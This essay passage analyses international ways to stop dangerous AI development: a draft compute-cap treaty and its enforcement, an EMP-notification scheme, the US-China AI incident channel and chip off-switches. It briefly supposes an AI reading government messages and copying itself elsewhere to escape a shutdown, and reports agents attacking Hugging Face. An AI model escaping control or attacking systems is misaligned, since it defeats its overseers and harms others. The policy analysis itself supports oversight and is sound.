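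Notification would still help. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Notice of a pulse would have to give the launch sites, the number of missiles and where they would explode, and reach the crews who watch the radar. It would also have to be believable, since a state planning a real first strike could send the same message. Other states might therefore insist on having officers at the launch site or on carrying out the operation jointly.

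Advance notice might also warn the AI. If it could read government messages, a day would be enough for it to send dozens of copies of itself elsewhere. Governments could instead send the notice by courier or through diplomats, but slower delivery would leave less time to persuade sceptical generals.

Hotlines are most useful for questions that a notice does not answer. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963. The American and Chinese defence ministries also have a telephone link, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. After a pulse, the equipment at either end might not work, so governments would have to settle everything important before the launch.

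The number of states that would have to consent depends on where the explosion happens. An explosion as high as the Starfish Prime test of 1962 would have a line of sight to the ground for about 2,200 kilometres in every direction. Over Germany, it would expose nearly every country in Europe and part of Russia. Under the UN Charter, an attacker without a Security Council resolution or a claim of self-defence would need the consent of every government whose territory the pulse damaged. To avoid retaliation, it would also need at least the agreement of every other nuclear power that might mistake the launch for an attack. A worldwide pulse would need the consent of almost every government, and governments that could agree on that could probably agree on something less destructive.

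### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most complete text of such an agreement is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence for decades if necessary. Earlier attempts include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

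The new draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers may use up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report the run in advance, hand over their code and data for review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anything above 10²⁴ is illegal. The limit for further training of existing models is 10²³. The ceiling is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴, though people could continue to use them.

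To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The last column of the table extends their calculation to larger clusters, assuming that these are equally efficient.

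| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | How hard Scher and colleagues think it is to find | Time to reach the banned level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |

The weak point is in the middle of the table, where a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips might escape detection and could complete a banned run in less than two weeks. That run would not produce a superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues set the ceiling well below the level they consider dangerous. But they estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, so after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 2.4 × 10²⁶. They would therefore also ban research into better training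 methods.

The draft sets out several steps to take before using force. A government that suspects a violation tells the state concerned, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, can then order an inspection, demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A state that attacks must publish its aims, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seize territory or overthrow a government. Article XII closely follows the article of the same number in the online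 supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Objections to the draft

Article XII claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against members and outsiders alike. The draft can settle the legality of such action only among its members, who would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression or retaliate for it. Outsiders and states that had left would not be bound by that promise. Members could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but they would first have to give up or disable their large chip clusters, and they could still face attack if they tried to build superintelligence.

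The exception for emergencies could also let governments skip the earlier steps. The largest AI site of March 2026 could exceed the ceiling in about 25 minutes and complete a run a thousand times the ceiling in 17 days. A government that believed its rival had expelled the inspectors and started such a run could use the exception to justify skipping sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Destroying the existing chips and chip factories would give the world a decade or more to respond to a violation, but they think their milder plan is more likely to be accepted and would be sufficient with strong verification.

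A more serious flaw is that China and the United States could each block challenge inspections on their own territory, because the council can approve one only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's Executive Council vote to stop it. Each superpower would also watch the other through its own intelligence services, as it does now. This may be enough for large sites, but it is much less reassuring for a cluster of 1,000 chips inside a military base.

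The draft is vague about protecting civilians. Members must minimise harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which sounds weaker than the existing duty to take all feasible precautions. An agreement cannot reduce states' duties under the law of armed conflict, so restating those duties in full would be safer. Scher and colleagues also decline to require that data centres be far from cities, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want them to be remote. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to its neighbours, but this is less likely if they use a missile than if they switch it off.

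Other critics question whether the world needs this treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that superintelligence would be fatal, but say far less about why a treaty is the best remedy and why it must come now. Scher and colleagues partly address this by comparing their plan with defensive technology, shorter pauses and automated safety research. They concede that centralising chips and monitoring researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more, a comparison that depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is.

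Scher and colleagues admit that the greatest obstacle is political. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that leaders without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief makes them less likely to sign a treaty, though it may also make them less likely to start a preventive war.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

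The United States and China have started with something much smaller. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to a White House fact sheet cited in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

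The announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for using the channel. OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a government could easily learn of an incident from its victims.

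By November the dialogue had started and the two countries were still establishing the direct channel, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed that the two leaders had agreed on guardrails, but neither government is known to have published any.

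Three days before that meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. As of early December 2026, neither government is known to have announced that the channel was open. Even a working channel would fall far short of what a strike or a pulse would require, since the public agreement does not cover missile launches, inspections or the use of force. The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, for example if an American AI shut down a Chinese hospital and China mistook this for a deliberate attack.

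### Switching off instead of destroying

Scher and colleagues' draft contains a milder remedy than Article XII. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must turn them off, and inspectors or instruments must confirm that they stay off. This need not kill anyone, the owner keeps the hardware, and the chips can be turned back on if the suspicion proves wrong. A government would need to change its own law first, since Colgan and colleagues found that no American authority could lawfully order such a shutdown at short notice. It would also need a list of the hospitals and other services that used the site, and time to move them elsewhere.

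An electricity meter alone could not confirm a shutdown. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site that claimed to need one megawatt for lighting, pumps and security could secretly run about 1,400 of them. Those chips could complete a banned training run in about eight days. Inspectors would have to disconnect the machines and seal them, or stay in the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites.

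Joint off-switches would work even against an owner who refused to cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either government could permanently disable the other's chips. Alternatively, chips could need a regularly renewed licence from several governments and stop working if any one of them withheld it. If either government can turn the chips off alone, it might do so by mistake or in anger over a trade dispute, or a hacker might trigger the shutdown. Requiring both governments to agree would let the offender protect its own project. A reasonable compromise might be a temporary shutdown that either side could start, but that would end after a few days unless inspectors found a violation.

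| Measure | What it can achieve | What it requires | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Shows whether a site is breaking the rules | Access and trusted inspectors | Does not stop a violation |
| Agreed power cut | Stops a known site and is easy to reverse | Domestic law and the operator's help | A government can refuse |
| Joint off-switch | Disables chips even if their owner objects | New or refitted chips | Misuse, hacking and loss of civilian services |
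| Airstrike | Destroys chips without the owner's consent | Willingness to risk war | Deaths, retaliation and surviving copies |

Off-switches built into chips are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to resist secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They hope that refitting existing chips would take another one or two years. Inspections and power cuts could start sooner, at least at the large sites that intelligence agencies already know about.

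An offer to switch off would also affect whether an attack was lawful. Self-defence is lawful only if it is necessary, so an attacker would have very little justification for striking a state that had turned off its chips and let inspectors watch them. If a state refused both, others could more easily ask the Security Council for sanctions or, in the worst case, for permission to attack.
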